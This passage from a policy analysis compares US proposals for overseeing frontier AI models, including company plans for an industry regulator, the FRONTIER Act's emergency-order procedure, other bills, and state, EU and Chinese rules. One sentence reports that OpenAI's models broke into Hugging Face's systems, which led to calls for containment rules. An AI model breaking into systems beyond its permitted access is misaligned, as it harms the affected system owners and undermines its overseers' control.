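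Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, published a similar plan on July 14. Three days later, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recount, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing its own version, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, would oversee the new body, according to Fortune (2026). Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) noted that nobody had explained what tests the body would run or who would pay for them. The commission's power over FINRA comes from securities law, so an AI body would probably need its own statute before it could bind a company that refused to join.

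Each plan suits the company that proposed it. Anthropic would benefit if competitors had to match precautions it already takes, and it has an obvious reason to want equal treatment, since it is the only company that officials forced to withdraw a model. OpenAI would get predictable launch dates and a single rulebook. It also wants federal agencies to stop buying products that rely on unevaluated frontier models in sensitive settings, which would hurt any competitor that had not gone through a recognised evaluation. Google would help run its own regulator, since industry representatives would share control of FARO with independent members, according to Tech Policy Press. FARO would depend on fees from a handful of companies, with Google among the largest, whereas FINRA oversees about 3,000 firms, so no one firm can easily dominate it.

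Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have defended open weights, though sometimes with reservations. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a 2024 essay that open models are safer because many outsiders can inspect them, and that they keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He added that selling access to models was not Meta's business. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Nvidia publishes open models and sells the chips that run them, so it gains when more companies can build on AI. Microsoft rents out computers that run both open and closed models, and in 2023 it proposed a licence for highly capable models.

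Khan argues that a law written for hosted models would either exempt open-weight models by accident or impose duties that nobody could perform. A developer can test an open-weight model before publishing it, but it can't report incidents it has no way of observing.

The Congressional Research Service lists continued voluntary cooperation as an option for Congress. The case for keeping reviews informal is that tests change faster than statutes. A law that named the hacking tests OpenAI retired before launching GPT-6 Astra would already be out of date. Legal definitions can also take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and Khan notes that four years later officials still had not decided which incidents companies must report. This argument is weaker against a statute that sets who must submit to testing and lets an agency choose the tests.

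### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 2. Its duties for frontier developers closely resembled those in state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would have overridden those laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

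Obernolte, Trahan and four other members then reworked the frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on July 23 (Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, called it imperfect but said Congress needed a bill that could pass. An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, goes further by requiring developers to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying a model. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a developer that broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day.

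| | FRONTIER Act | Great American AI Act draft | AI Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Frontier models, with more duties for large developers | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Main duty | Public risk report, plus audits and outside assessments for larger developers | Public risk report and safety framework | Take part in federal testing |
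| Who decides on the launch | The developer, unless the commerce secretary issues an emergency order | The developer | The developer, once it has complied |
| Deadline | Report by the day of launch | Report by the day of launch | Before launch |
| Right of appeal | A hearing, then a federal court | Unclear | Unclear |
| Status | Sent to two House committees on July 23, 2026 | Partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act | Sent to a Senate committee on September 29, 2025 |

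The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would place its heaviest duties on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire a federally licensed assessor to report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were adequate. The assessor would also examine models used only inside the company, which the June order's review mostly misses. The act would not require a government test before launch.

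Two narrower House bills appeared in June. The House Science Committee approved one that would write CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The other would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026).

Progress since August has been slow. Subramanyam sought a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September and wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. Trahan and Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately (U.S. Representative Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for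 House Leaders to Act Immediately*). The next day, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act was among them or whether a committee has voted on it since. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

### An emergency order in place of a phone call

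The part of the FRONTIER Act most relevant to informal approval would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The procedure has five main steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary finding and normally gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too close.
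2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and lasts up to 45 days. Congressional committees must receive a copy within three days.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The secretary must share the information behind the order, show adequate evidence for it and decide within 30 days of the request.
4. To keep the restriction going, the secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days and is renewable on new findings.
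5. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

If this bill had applied to Fable 5 in June, Anthropic would have received written reasons and could have seen the government's evidence at a hearing. But the bill keeps courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one exists, except on constitutional claims. The controls lasted only 18 days, so they could have ended before a judge could review them on any other grounds. Under existing law, by contrast, one of Anthropic's customers was able to sue within eleven days.

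Anthropic's main defence, that other public models could do the same things, might not have succeeded either. The bill counts help with a cyber weapon only if it is "not publicly available", which supports that defence. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only when a source other than an AI model provides it. A court would have to decide how the two provisions apply together.

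The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This rule covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a launch, so it could apply to a request like the one to OpenAI. A developer could ask a court to declare such a request unlawful, but a company that wants good relations with officials would have little reason to.

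Officials could get around this restriction by giving another reason. Neither the fear of foreign spies in Lutnick's letter to Anthropic nor the reported worry about computing power for Mythos Preview is obviously a claim of imminent catastrophe. An official could also describe a requested delay as ordinary caution. The bill would therefore discourage the most dramatic interventions but leave plenty of room for milder ones.

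### California, New York, Europe and China

Several governments already have written rules for AI models, but most of them require disclosure and not approval.

| System | What it covers | Duty before or at launch | Approval before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on the model | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same models, from January 1, 2027 | Publish safety information | No |
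| EU AI Act | General-purpose models presumed risky above 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its risks | No |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Services for the Chinese public that could influence opinion | Pass a security assessment and file with the authorities | Yes, in practice |

California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to follow practices that Anthropic and other developers had adopted voluntarily. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York modelled the final version of its law on California's but shortened the normal reporting deadline to 72 hours.

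The European Union is stricter, though developers don't need the European Commission's permission to launch a model. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the threshold. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and it can require them to restrict or recall a model. The rules cover foreign companies that offer models in the EU, and the safety duties apply even to open-weight models above the threshold.

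China calls its rule a filing requirement, but a company can't lawfully open a covered AI service to the public until the authorities accept its application. Officials examine the service's answers, including those on politically sensitive subjects, so a completed filing gives little information about the model's hacking ability. The rule covers services offered to people in mainland China, so it does not by itself stop a Chinese company from publishing model weights for users abroad.

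### Where a statute would help

Requests are much faster to start than written law. Officials needed only OpenAI's agreement to limit GPT-5.6, whereas the FRONTIER Act has not become law. Even if it had passed on the last day of 2026, the Commerce Department would have had until late June 2027 to write the main rules. Large developers would have had until the end of 2027 to publish their frameworks. The largest would not have needed an outside assessor until a year after the department licensed the first one, so probably not before mid-2028. In an emergency, however, the commerce secretary could act as quickly as Lutnick did in June. Passing the law and building the institutions would take time, but informal reviews could continue in the meantime.

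A statute would do more for equal treatment. Every covered developer would know what it had to publish, and any that received a final emergency order would get written reasons that its competitors could read. Officials would find it harder to accept a jailbreak in one company's model and punish a similar flaw in another's. But the FRONTIER Act does not require the secretary to publish a provisional order, so the public might not learn about the first 45 days of a restriction. The act also has no explicit rule, like the one in Anthropic's framework, that equally capable models must meet the same standard. A developer claiming unequal treatment would have to rely on the general ban on arbitrary decisions and appeal first to the secretary who issued the order.

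A law would apply to any company that used enough computation, including new ones that officials had never thought to contact, so its reach would depend heavily on the threshold. By Epoch AI's estimates, the FRONTIER Act would have covered xAI's Grok 4 but not OpenAI's GPT-5, which was nearly as capable. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have covered both but not Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which was almost as capable as they were.

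This problem is likely to grow as training becomes more efficient, and the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. Anthropic suggests adding a threshold based on a model's abilities, which would match the danger more closely. Developers would then have to test a model to find out whether the law applied to it, but the leading developers already test their models.

A statute would share the main weakness of requests when it comes to downloadable foreign models. The FRONTIER Act would in principle cover foreign companies that do business in the United States, and would require a new report when a company publishes a model's weights. But a developer with no American staff or property could ignore the fines, and an emergency order can't recall a file that people have already downloaded. The order would also bind anyone who knowingly acted with the developer, but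 probably not an American cloud company that downloaded the weights on its own. Congress could write separate duties for cloud companies or adopt OpenAI's proposed limits on federal purchases, but either would restrict use only within the United States, and foreign attackers could still run the model.

A new president can undo an executive order more easily than a statute. President Trump cancelled President Biden's reporting duty on his first day back in office, and a later president could end the June order as easily, but only Congress could repeal the FRONTIER Act. A hostile administration could still neglect the act. The commerce secretary would appoint the official who writes the rules and licenses the assessors, and no one else could issue an emergency order. As a partial safeguard, the bill would let state attorneys general sue developers that failed to publish reports or hire assessors.

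Replacing state laws could leave a gap before federal duties begin. The FRONTIER Act sets no delay for overriding state laws, so it would do so immediately, but large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework. The bill blocks state requirements that impose "new substantive obligations", and courts might disagree about whether "new" exempts California's existing law. If it does not, no American law would require a safety framework for up to a year. Khan warned of the same gap in OpenAI's plan. Congress could avoid it by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties begin.
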